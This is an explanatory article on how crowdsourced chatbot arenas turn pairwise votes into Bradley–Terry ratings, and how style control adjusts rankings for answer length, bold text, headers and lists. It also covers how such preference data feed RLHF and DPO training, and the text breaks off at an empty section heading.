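# Formatting and style preferences in crowdsourced chatbot comparisons and their effect on trained models

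## How does a public chatbot arena turn votes into a ranking?

A chatbot arena is a public website where people compare two anonymous chatbot answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Each chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned to write by training on very large amounts of text. The site's operators use the votes to calculate a rating for each model and publish the ratings on a leaderboard. Arenas exist because many requests to chatbots have no answer key. A program cannot mark a wedding speech or travel advice as easily as a multiple-choice exam, so arenas have the people who made the requests judge the answers.

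Voters tend to choose longer answers with more bold text, lists and headers. They may be rewarding appearance, or the better answers may also be better organised. The difference matters to anyone who reads a leaderboard, and also to anyone who uses a chatbot, because developers train models on human choices like these.

### The main arena

Members of LMSYS, a research collective with roots at the University of California, Berkeley, put the best-known arena online as Chatbot Arena in April 2023. Their launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), ranked nine open models on the first week's 4,700 votes. The site became known as LMSYS Chatbot Arena. In September 2024 it moved to its own website, which LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) presented as a step towards independence, and became LMArena. The team announced in April 2025 that it was forming a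 company (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The company later shortened its name to Arena, a change that the encyclopedia entry *Arena (AI platform)* dates to 28 January 2026. By then it counted more than five million monthly users.

Arena earns its money by selling evaluations, and its customers include the laboratories whose models it ranks. That business had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). When the founders announced the company, LMArena promised a leaderboard with no bias towards any provider, one that would "faithfully reflect our community's preferences by design". The company could keep this promise and still publish a ranking that rewards bold text, if the community prefers it.

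Other arenas work in much the same way. One run by the French government had collected 250,000 votes by February 2026, mostly on conversations in French (*compar:IA*, 2026).

### One battle

Each comparison, called a battle, begins when a user types a prompt on any subject. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena*, the main paper on the site's design, that they preset no prompts because they wanted requests as varied as those in real use. The site draws two models, sends both the prompt, and shows their answers side by side without naming the models. Users who cannot decide may keep chatting with both models until they prefer one.

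The user then votes for one of the two answers, or chooses "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a help page from November 2026, describes the same sequence and adds that the site draws two new models for the next prompt. Votes that users cast after they know the models' names do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that mention a model or its maker, since a chatbot that identifies itself as Claude, for example, is no longer anonymous.

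The designers asked voters to compare two answers instead of marking each out of ten because thousands of strangers would never apply one marking scheme consistently. This makes voting simpler, but each vote carries very little information. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) analyses public data in which each row holds a prompt, the names of the two models and a label for the outcome, but not the voter's reason. A conference poster for the project, also by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, shows a sample battle in which one answer misreads the question, the other is "Correct, well organized", and the user votes for the second. The database would store the same record whether the user chose that answer for its correctness or its organisation.

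### From votes to ratings

A simple count of wins would mislead, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look strong. Arenas therefore use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that turns wins and losses into one strength score per competitor. If model A has strength $\beta_A$ and model B has strength $\beta_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}$$

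If two models have equal strengths, each has a probability of one half of winning. Only the difference between strengths matters, so adding the same constant to every strength leaves the probabilities unchanged. The odds that A beats B, meaning A's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing, equal $e^{\beta_A - \beta_B}$.

Maximum likelihood estimation finds the strength scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A has beaten B in three battles out of four. The odds are 3 to 1, so the best-fitting difference in strength is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Suppose B has also beaten C in three out of four. Adding differences in strength multiplies the odds, so the model predicts that A would beat C at odds of 9 to 1, even though the two have never met. With hundreds of chatbots and far more votes, the results are never this consistent, and the fitted scores are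 the best compromise among them.

Chatbot Arena first used the Elo system from chess, which updates two players' ratings after each game and so gives recent games more weight. That suits chess players, whose strength changes over the years. Most chatbot models stay fixed after release, and the arena has the full record of battles, so the order of the battles carries no useful information. The site therefore switched to Bradley–Terry in December 2023, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported more stable ratings as a result.

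The chess scale survived the switch. On it, a lead of 400 points means tenfold odds of winning, about a 91 percent chance. With ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$ the formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If one model is rated 1,200 and another 1,100, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to the power −0.25 is about 0.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 is 0.64, so the higher-rated model has a 64 percent chance of winning. *GenAI Arena* (2024), a paper on an arena for image and video models, gives the same figure for this pair of ratings. A 10-point lead means a chance of about 51 percent. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks AI agents on data-science work, puts Claude Opus 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol by 133 points, or odds of about 2.15 to 1.

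Published descriptions of Arena's scale do not all agree. In a technical post, Arena describes multiplying the Bradley–Terry coefficients by 400 and adding 1,000. If those coefficients are the natural-logarithm strengths defined above, a 100-point lead means only a 56 percent chance of winning, and *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) converts the scores that way. There is more evidence for the tenfold reading, in which a 100-point lead means a 64 percent chance. The arena's early rating code, reproduced in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024), uses a scale of 400 and a base of 10. Early votes also fit this reading better. LMSYS's December 2023 list put GPT-4-Turbo 99 points above Claude 2.1, and in the data that Chiang and colleagues published up to January 2024, GPT-4-Turbo won 76 percent of battles between the two. The comparison is rough because the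 two sets of figures cover different periods, but 76 percent is closer to 64 than to 56.

Ties make such percentages harder to interpret. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, so a figure of 64 percent could stand for 54 percent wins, 20 percent ties and 26 percent losses. The public data label "both are bad" as a kind of tie, and an analyst who treats it as one gives two bad answers the same effect on the ratings as two excellent ones. Some researchers drop ties. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of formatting in the French arena, keeps only the 137,293 French-language battles with a clear winner.

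The last step converts ratings into ranks. Each rating has a confidence interval, a range that accounts for chance in which votes came in. In the scheme of Chiang and colleagues, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, so models with overlapping intervals may share a rank. Arena lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes, according to its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. New and leading models appear in more battles than others, and the calculation reweights the votes to correct for this.

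A ranking computed from votes alone is called a raw ranking. Arena's leaderboard software, which LMArena released as open source, can also add features of an answer's presentation to the Bradley–Terry model. This adjustment is called style control.

### Markdown and style

Chatbots format their answers with markdown, plain-text codes that a chat window displays as headers, bold text, lists and code blocks. A number sign at the start of a line makes a header, a hyphen there makes a bullet point, and two asterisks on each side of a phrase make it bold. The model writes these codes the same way it writes words.

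Imagine that a user asks how to keep bread fresh. One model might reply in plain prose:

You can keep bread in a closed bag at room temperature if you will eat it within two or three days. You can slice and freeze the rest, then toast the slices straight from the freezer. I'd avoid the fridge, where bread goes stale faster.

Another might give the same advice under a header:

> #### Keeping bread fresh
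>
> - **Next two or three days:** closed bag at room temperature
> - **Longer:** slice, freeze, and toast straight from the freezer
> - **Avoid:** the fridge, where bread goes stale faster

A style feature is a countable property of an answer's presentation. The prose version has 40 words and no markup, while the formatted version has 30 words, one header, three list items and three bold phrases. Length and markup often increase together in real answers, but they are separate features, and here the formatted version is shorter. Style here includes length but not tone, humour or word choice. Length is hard to classify because an answer may be long because it repeats itself or because it contains more.

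### From votes to training

The record of a battle can also serve as a training example. The prompt, the two answers and a label for the preferred answer together form one item of preference data. The French arena exists partly to produce such data, which *compar:IA* describes as scarce for most languages other than English. Two common training methods depend on preference data.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works in two stages. Developers first train a reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a single number, to give each answer a score that predicts which answer people prefer. If $r(x, y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, training adjusts the reward model so that

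$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}$$

matches the labels as closely as possible. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with individual answers in place of whole models. Because the reward model receives the full text of each answer, markdown codes included, anything that winning answers have in common can raise the score. In the second stage a language model, called the policy, writes answers to many prompts, and the reward model scores them. The training algorithm then changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty usually keeps the policy from drifting too far from the model it started as.

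Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. For each pair, it makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO keeps the formula above but replaces the score with a multiple of the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the frozen copy.

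Human votes are slow to collect, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that chooses between two answers in place of a human. They can use its choices to label preference data or to compute a ranking. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) fits the same Bradley–Terry model to battles whether a person or an LLM judge decided them.

Arena says in *How It Works* that it shares some user feedback with developers to help them build better models, and its policy allows it to share conversation data with companies that test unreleased models on the site. LMArena has also told users that their preferences "have already changed how models are trained". The company has an interest in this being true, and it did not specify in that statement which models changed or how.

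### Three claims to keep apart

People often conflate three claims about formatting in arenas that need separate evidence. The first is that voters comparing two answers favour certain formatting. The cleanest test of this would keep the content the same and change only the markup, as with the advice about bread.

Voters' preference for formatting can affect a ranking only to the extent that some models format more than others, because the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between models. If every model used headers and bold text to the same degree, the order of the leaderboard would stay the same even if voters strongly preferred both. Evidence that voters prefer formatting is therefore not enough to show that the preference affects rankings.

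The claim that training passes the preference on to chatbots requires evidence about the chatbots themselves. A skewed leaderboard changes a chatbot only if a developer acts on it by training on the votes, using a reward model or LLM judge with the same bias, or choosing which version to release based on its arena score. A chatbot may also have learned to format heavily from another source, such as example answers written by its developer's staff.

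## How does style control separate presentation from the rest of a rating?

In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, shared sixth place on the arena's overall leaderboard. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, was sixteenth, which did not match what Claude users reported. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who worked on the arena, addressed this mismatch in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, an August 2024 post. They estimated how much presentation adds to a model's chance of winning and left that part out of its rating.

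### Adding style to the regression

The Bradley–Terry model is a form of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several inputs. Its input is a table with one row per battle and one column per model. Each row has a 1 in the left-hand model's column, a −1 in the right-hand model's column, and zeros everywhere else. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won and 0 otherwise. The regression fits a weight to each column, and these weights are the models' strengths.

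Li and colleagues added four columns to this table. They cover an answer's length in tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes) and its numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. Each new column holds the difference between the two answers on one style feature, and its weight is a style coefficient. The chance that A beats B becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

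where $z_1$ to $z_4$ are the four differences and $\gamma_1$ to $\gamma_4$ their coefficients. Li and colleagues describe the length difference as having an Arena score of its own. It works almost like an extra competitor that helps whichever side wrote more.

The regression estimates model strengths and style coefficients together, and the style-controlled leaderboard ranks models by strength alone. A controlled rating therefore predicts how a model would do if both answers in every battle had the same length and amount of markup.

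### Measuring a difference in style

Voters would hardly notice 20 extra tokens in a 500-token answer, but 20 extra tokens double the length of a 20-token answer. Li and colleagues therefore divide the difference between the two answers by their sum:

$$\frac{\text{feature}_A - \text{feature}_B}{\text{feature}_A + \text{feature}_B}$$

For 600 tokens against 300, this gives 300/900, or 0.333. Comparing 40 tokens against 20 also gives 0.333, because the result depends only on the ratio of the two lengths. It always lies between −1 and 1. Li and colleagues then "normalize" the result, which in a regression like this ordinarily means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. A value of 1 then represents a difference of typical size for any feature, so the coefficients for length and headers are comparable.

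The idea of putting length into the regression came from an automatic benchmark. In AlpacaEval, an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and judges of this kind also tend to favour long answers. Dubois and colleagues (2024) published a length-controlled version that adds the length difference to a logistic regression and then predicts how often the model would win if the lengths were equal. Li and colleagues cite it as a recent use of the technique. It scales the difference in another way, dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the differences and then applying the hyperbolic tangent, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1:

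$$\tanh\left(\frac{\text{feature}_A - \text{feature}_B}{\sigma}\right)$$

*What Wins a Vote?* uses a simpler measure for the French arena, the plain difference. Because the choice of measure matters, the table below compares all three for four pairs of lengths. The AlpacaEval values use an invented standard deviation of 300 tokens, and the other two measures are shown before any standardizing.

| Lengths in tokens | Plain difference | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena |
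|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 20 | 20 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| 520 and 500 | 20 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 600 and 300 | 300 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 3,300 and 3,000 | 300 | 0.76 | 0.05 |

With either of the first two measures, an extra 300 tokens count the same whether the shorter answer has 300 tokens or 3,000. The arena's formula gives a value near zero in the second case. It works less well with small counts, because one header against none gives a value of 1, the same as ten against none. If neither answer has a header, the formula divides zero by zero, so the analyst has to supply a value, and zero is the natural choice.

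### The 2024 coefficients

LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the same post on the research group's own blog, reports the coefficients from three versions of the regression:

| Style features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

In the battle of 600 tokens against 300, the standardized difference is 1 if the standard deviation of the length feature is also 0.333, a value used here only for illustration. If the two models are equally strong and use the same markup, the exponent in the formula is −0.249, and the longer answer has a 56 percent chance of winning. On the leaderboard's scale, where 400 points mean tenfold odds, one unit of $\beta$ equals about 174 points, so the longer answer has an advantage of about 43 points.

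The markdown coefficients are much smaller. A difference of one standard deviation corresponds to about 5 points for lists, 4 for headers and 3 for bold. LMSYS called length the dominant style factor and the markdown effects "second order".

When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, the one for bold nearly tripled, and the one for headers almost doubled. Long answers usually contain more of all three, so without length, the markdown coefficients absorb part of the advantage of long answers. Leaving out markdown instead raises the length coefficient only from 0.249 to 0.267. The 0.031 for lists is the advantage associated with having more lists than an opponent whose answer is equally long and has as many headers and bold phrases. Neither that figure nor the 0.111 isolates the effect of lists. If a voter likes a long, thoroughly formatted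 answer as a whole, the vote gives the regression little information for dividing the credit among these features.

### Why a wordy model loses points

Suppose models A and B meet in 1,000 battles. In half of them their answers are equally long, and A wins 50 percent. In the other half A's answers are twice as long as B's, and A wins 56 percent. Overall A wins 53 percent, a raw lead of about 21 points. With a length column added, A's controlled lead is zero because A has no advantage when lengths are equal, and the length coefficient accounts for all the extra wins.

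The 21 points follow from A's average excess of length. A's answers were one standard deviation longer in half the battles and no longer in the rest, an average of half a standard deviation, and half of 43 points is 21 or 22. The same holds, roughly, for a full leaderboard. In a regression with a column for every model, the fitted formula always predicts exactly as many wins for each model as it really had. If the style terms now account for some of those wins, the model's own strength has to shrink by about the same amount:

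$$\beta_m^{\text{controlled}} \approx \beta_m^{\text{raw}} - \sum_k \gamma_k \, \bar{z}_{m,k}$$

Here $\bar{z}_{m,k}$ is the average difference between model $m$ and its opponents on feature $k$. The approximation works best when the battles are fairly close and the opponents' own ratings do not shift much on average. A model that matches its opponents in length and markup keeps about the same rating, while a terse model gains points and a wordy one loses them.

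The example depends on A sometimes writing at the same length as B. If A wrote twice as much as B in every battle and won 56 percent of them, A might be 43 points stronger, with length having no effect, or the two might be equally strong, with length accounting for A's entire advantage. Both explanations would fit the data equally well, and more votes would not distinguish them. Whenever each model has a fixed style value and the style difference in a battle is one model's value minus the other's, the model columns can reproduce that difference exactly, so a separate style coefficient cannot be estimated.

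The style coefficients therefore depend on how the difference between two models' answers varies from battle to battle. The length coefficient, for example, reflects how votes differ between battles in which model A's answer was longer than usual relative to model B's and battles in which it was shorter than usual. The arena has many of both because the same model may answer one prompt in a line and the next in two pages.

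The adjustment then uses those coefficients to correct for the habits themselves. This is reasonable because voters see one battle without knowing which models they are reading, so they cannot treat habitual wordiness differently from occasional wordiness. The correction is less reliable if something else also changes when an answer runs longer than usual. For instance, a model might write more on subjects it knows well, and the extra wins would then come from its knowledge. LMSYS raised a version of this problem. A model that works through a reasoning question step by step writes a longer answer and is also more likely to be right, so the regression attributes some of the benefit of being right to length. LMSYS therefore called the analysis observational and said it hoped to run randomized trials.

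### What happened to the 2024 ranking

LMSYS recalculated the leaderboard with each set of style features. These are some of the overall ranks from August 2024:

| Model | Raw | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
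| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

With style control, Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4o mini and xAI's Grok-2 mini fell twelve places, while the top model kept its position. Some models moved more on prompts the arena classes as hard. Claude 3 Opus went from 14th to 7th there, GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first. LMSYS also listed Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, though it stayed 6th overall and gained only one place on hard prompts.

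A small change in score can cause a large change in rank. Five models tied for sixth place in the raw ranking, so a change of a few points was enough to separate them.

The table also shows that length does not dominate for every model. Claude 3 Opus rose two places when LMSYS controlled for length alone, and eight when it controlled for markdown alone. Controlling for markdown alone also produced GPT-4o mini's entire fall. The formula above suggests why. A model's movement depends on the coefficient multiplied by the model's average excess, so a feature with a modest coefficient can have a large effect on a model's rank if the model uses it much more or much less than its opponents do. Part of the markdown-only effect is due to length, though. With both sets of features in the regression, Claude 3 Opus ranked tenth instead of eighth.

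### Waiting time as a style feature

Mathematically, the extra columns can represent features other than formatting. LMSYS suggested counting words associated with refusals, or having a model pick out style features automatically, and wrote that what counts as a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation". SEAL Showdown, a rival leaderboard from the data company Scale AI, shows how much that interpretation matters.

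Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a Bradley–Terry regression with three style features, which are the differences between two answers in token count, total number of markdown elements, and loading time. These are plain differences, whereas LMSYS used ratios. Showdown's users chat with a model of their choice, and the application occasionally offers them a second, anonymous answer to compare with that model's next one. Scale AI therefore also added a term for any advantage of the model that the user was already talking to.

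Voters preferred slower answers. Scale AI guessed that people take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought, but added that some unmeasured factor could explain the pattern instead. Controlling for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers, from second place to seventh. With all three features in the regression, it came third. This is probably because long answers take longer to load, so controlling for loading time alone also captures some of the effect of length. The same problem inflated the markdown coefficients in 2024.

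Overall, style control moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models on the site, from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first. OpenAI's o3 rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI controlled for markdown alone. Scale AI got o3's answers through OpenAI's API, where the model often wrote without markdown, so voters often saw plain text.

Loading time is harder to control for than bold text. Scale AI found that extended thinking helped on difficult prompts, where the slower variants of Claude beat the faster ones. A regression that controls for loading time may therefore remove part of the rating gain from extended thinking, even though the wait itself has no value to anyone.

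### From an option to the default

Style control began as an alternative view of the leaderboard. A copy from around April 2025 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, still lists models by raw rank, with the style-controlled rank beside it. ChatGPT-4o and Grok 3 share second place in the raw ranking, two points apart. With style control, ChatGPT-4o remains second and Grok 3 falls to fifth.

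LMArena made style control the default soon afterwards, most likely when it relaunched its site in late May 2025. Its relaunch post of 27 May listed style control among the site's features but did not call it the default. Style control must have been the default by 26 August, when, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company set its leaderboard for web-search models back to ordinary Bradley–Terry because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. LLM Reference, a website that tracks benchmarks, labelled the style-controlled text ranking the "default view" in October 2026.

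Rankings still differ visibly with and without style control. On 15 December 2025, the default, style-controlled ranking for French prompts in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) had four Anthropic models in its top nine. The raw ranking that LMArena published six days and about 600 votes later had one. Individual places in these lists mean little, since the confidence intervals of most of the leading models stretched from first place to around fortieth. But the Claude models also gained from style control in 2024.

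Newer models have since overtaken those in the 2024 table. On Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November 2026, Claude 3 Opus ranked 268th of 427 models, GPT-4o mini 277th and Grok-2 mini 287th. This is the same order that style control gave them in 2024. Without style control, their order that year was reversed, and the two small models were ten places ahead of Opus. Arena publishes its leaderboard history with and without style control for text, vision, search and document tasks, so readers can compare the two versions over time. Its leaderboards for web development, images and video come in only one version.

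In July 2025 LMArena revised how its regression reweights votes. This widened confidence intervals, so more models now tie, and a small style adjustment is less likely to create a gap between a model's raw and style-controlled ranks.

In May 2026 Arena extended the method to two biases unrelated to formatting. It had been turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through, and found that users favoured the answer on the left and that models did better when another model from the same company had written the earlier answers in the conversation. Arena added a variable for each bias to its rating regression, as LMSYS had done for length, to estimate the bias separately from the models' ratings. Position is an ideal case for this method because being on the left cannot make an answer better, whereas being longer can.

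LMArena (2025) found the style coefficients "fairly stable" in votes from April to July 2025. It also released 140,000 conversations from those months with token and markdown counts attached, and its open-source ranking code includes an example that fits the style-controlled leaderboard, so outsiders can repeat the calculation or try other features.

### What one coefficient per feature leaves out

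Each style feature gets a single coefficient for all the prompts in a ranking. Voters may welcome a list when they ask for a packing plan and dislike one when they ask for a condolence letter, but the coefficient reflects only the average of the two. A model that saves its lists for packing plans wins more votes with them than the coefficient predicts, and the regression attributes the extra wins to the model's strength. A model that puts lists everywhere annoys some voters, and then loses further points because the regression treats every list as an advantage. Arena's decision about its search leaderboard shows that such differences between kinds of prompt are large enough to matter. Ranking each category separately, as LMSYS did for hard prompts, helps only where the categories match the differences in taste.

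The same problem arises within a single feature, because the formula treats a doubling of length the same at every scale. Going from 50 tokens to 100 may add a needed explanation, while going from 2,000 to 4,000 may make the answer hard to find. If voters mark answers down beyond a certain length, a very wordy model loses votes for its excess and then loses points again in the adjustment. Replacing the single coefficient with a curve could allow for a best length, but it would require estimating more numbers and make the leaderboard harder to explain.

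Counts also describe formatting only crudely. Three bold phrases can mark the three facts a reader needs or three random words, and the regression counts them the same way. The 2024 version has no variables for tables, emoji, code blocks or a friendly tone. If voters like a feature that the regression omits, its effect still counts towards a model's strength, except for the part that correlates with length or the markup being counted. A developer therefore gains little in the controlled rating by making all answers longer, but could still gain from a presentational habit that the regression doesn't measure.

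## Which features of an answer go with winning votes?

In 2024 Li and colleagues added four style features to the arena's regression: length, headers, bold text and lists. *What Wins a Vote?*, the September 2026 study of the French government's arena, uses thirteen features and covers 137,293 votes on 116 models. It adds emoji, code blocks, readability, sentence length and variety of vocabulary. In 11 percent of the battles the conversation continued after the vote, so the study counts only the text the user had seen when voting.

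### Bold text, length and vocabulary in the French arena

The study reports each coefficient as a change in the odds of winning. When the regression includes only the models and five formatting features, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its opponent has 19.0 percent higher odds of winning. Between two equally strong models, this raises its chance of winning from 50 to 54 percent, equivalent to about 30 points on the leaderboard's scale. The table shows how the figures change as more features are added to the regression.

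| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features | With all thirteen features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

Bold has the highest figure of the formatting features in every column. The figure for lists ends up so close to zero that it could be due to chance. The last column covers only the 127,092 battles with all thirteen measurements. In those battles, the figure for bold was 20.4 percent before the regression included length and language, so the smaller sample does not explain its drop.

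Vocabulary variety is the share of different words in a stretch of 50 words, averaged over the whole answer. It is nearly unrelated to length, and voters can notice it only by reading, whereas they can see bold text at a glance. Its association with winning votes held, at 13.3 percent, when the study excluded capitalised words as a rough way of removing names. The association may still reflect substance, since answers full of specific technical terms score high. Readability and average sentence length made no clear difference once the regression included the other features.

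These effects on any one vote are modest. A regression that included formatting and the models predicted the winner correctly in 63.5 percent of battles. Adding length and all the language features raised this to 64.2 percent. Most of what decides a single battle is either unpredictable or something the thirteen features do not measure.

### Why the features share credit

Formatting features overlap with each other, just as length and markdown did in 2024. Suppose that bold and lists each add 0.10 to the logarithm of the odds, per standard deviation, and that they correlate at 0.6. A regression with bold alone would then give it a coefficient of about

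$$0.10 + 0.6 \times 0.10 = 0.16$$

because battles with extra bold text usually have extra lists too, and bold gets the credit for some of their effect. Lists alone would also get about 0.16. Anyone who added the two separate results together would count the overlap twice.

Putting both features in one regression can in principle separate their effects, but the estimates then depend on battles where the two features don't go together, such as those where one answer has more bold text and the other has more list items. Such battles become rarer as the correlation between the features increases. Compared with unrelated features, a correlation of 0.6 makes the uncertainty of each coefficient about 1.25 times as large, and a correlation of 0.95 makes it more than three times as large.

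In the French data, the coefficients for headers and lists each fell by about 60 percent when the regression also included the other formatting features. *What Wins a Vote?* also tested all ten pairs of formatting features to see whether particular combinations matter, for example whether bold text helps more in an answer that has headers. It found no combination whose effect was distinguishable from chance.

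The small coefficient for length, 8.3 percent, needs the same caution, because one of the thirteen features is partly an inverse measure of length. That feature is the ratio of different words to total words, calculated without the 50-word window, and it falls as an answer grows because words start to repeat. Its coefficient is −26.3 percent, so a longer answer benefits from both the length coefficient and its lower ratio. The 8.3 percent is what length adds when two answers match on this ratio, which answers of very different lengths rarely do. Before the regression included the language features, length had the largest coefficient.

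Differences between models also inflate the raw associations. When the regression doesn't control for which model wrote each answer, bold goes with 29.1 percent higher odds of winning and vocabulary variety with 32.3 percent higher odds. The association with average sentence length shrinks even more sharply when the models are included, from 23.7 percent higher odds to 2.3 percent. French voters apparently preferred models that write long sentences, but had little preference for the answers in which those models wrote longer sentences than usual.

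### Later turns, subjects and tasks

Nearly nine in ten of the French battles ended in a vote after a single prompt. In a regression that included only formatting features, bold was associated with 30.1 percent higher odds of winning in these battles, and 7.4 percent higher odds in battles where the user sent two or more prompts before voting. When the regression included all thirteen features, the increase associated with bold fell from 15.8 percent in single-prompt battles to 3.1 percent in longer ones. The declines were smaller for length, from 10.9 to 7.7 percent, and vocabulary variety, from 16.2 to 13.7 percent, and chance could explain both.

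Part of the drop might come from how the study counts bold phrases. It totals them across all of a model's answers so far, so a model that consistently uses more bold than its opponent has a larger lead after four turns than after one. If voters react to how an answer looks rather than to the total, each counted phrase will seem to matter less in longer conversations. This cannot be the main reason, though, because the study counts list items the same way and their figure changed little (9.0 percent against 7.8).

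A more serious difficulty is that users decide whether to continue. They may do so when the first two answers are equally good or the task is hard, or the people who continue may be more patient readers in general. *What Wins a Vote?* therefore treats the gap as a difference between two groups of battles, not as evidence that a longer conversation makes people care less about bold text. The gap stayed almost the same when the study let the effect of formatting vary by subject.

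Bold text had a positive coefficient in all 14 subjects large enough to analyse, from 15.0 percent in education to 63.7 percent in politics and government. Small groups of battles produce noisy figures, so the order of the subjects means little. The kind of task mattered more, especially for code blocks:

| Task | Battles | Bold | Code blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 44,870 | +26.7%* | −1.0% |
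| Writing | 12,587 | +15.1%* | −6.1%* |
| Code | 9,749 | +28.1%* | +13.1%* |
| List or table | 2,956 | +7.8% | +16.8%* |
| Summary | 2,943 | +34.7%* | −4.5% |
| Advice | 2,618 | +38.9%* | −1.5% |
| Translation | 2,451 | −11.8% | +23.2%* |

An asterisk marks a figure whose 95 percent interval excludes zero. Code blocks help an answer win votes when the user asks for code or a translation, but hurt its chances when the user asks for a piece of writing. Averaged over all tasks, they seem to have no effect. The benefit in translation may arise because a box separates the translated text from the chatbot's remarks and makes the translation easy to copy. Bold text has no obvious use in a translation, and its estimate there is negative, although the interval includes zero.

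The study used unvalidated keyword rules to sort prompts into tasks, and about a third of the prompts matched none of them. It also estimated 45 combinations of task and feature, of which about two would be statistically significant by chance alone. The result for code is still plausible enough to believe, and it shows how a single coefficient can hide opposite preferences across tasks.

### How often does the longer answer win?

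The French figures come from regressions. Simple counts from three other collections of votes show how large the advantage of longer answers looks before adjustment.

In October 2026, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026, *RSI Arena*) ran a small arena for ten chatbots that AI agents had trained from the same base model, along with the base model's official chat version. Visitors to a language model conference voted on site, and others voted online. The longer answer won 72 percent of the 999 votes in which one side won and the lengths differed. It won 57 percent of the time when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81 percent when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Each of the groups they compared had between 88 and 220 votes, so the 57 percent may differ from 50 percent only by chance.

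In Scale AI's arena, the left-hand answer won 67 percent of battles when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other and 20 percent when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Some of the remaining battles were ties. Scale AI also found that answers with more formatting won more often, but it counted all markdown elements together, so the result does not separate the effect of bold text from that of lists.

The gap was smaller in the arena's early years. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared winning and losing answers in a public set of about 55,000 Chatbot Arena battles:

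| In the 49,865 pairs they used | Winning answers | Losing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 192 | 160 |
| With a list | 38.8% | 31.7% |
| With an exclamation mark | 18.5% | 15.8% |
| With bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| With emoji | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Winning answers were 20 percent longer on average than losing ones. Bold text was rare, but it appeared 1.7 times as often in winning answers. These figures don't account for which model wrote each answer. A strong model that happens to write long, well-formatted answers would produce the same pattern even if voters cared only about what the answers said.

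That problem affects the 72 percent figure from RSI Arena. Models that wrote longer answers also tended to have higher ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.78 between a model's median answer length and its raw rating. Some chatbots gave very short answers, which an opponent could beat with little formatting. One had a median answer length of 473 characters, and more than a fifth of its answers were shorter than 150.

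### Two sets of coefficients from one small arena

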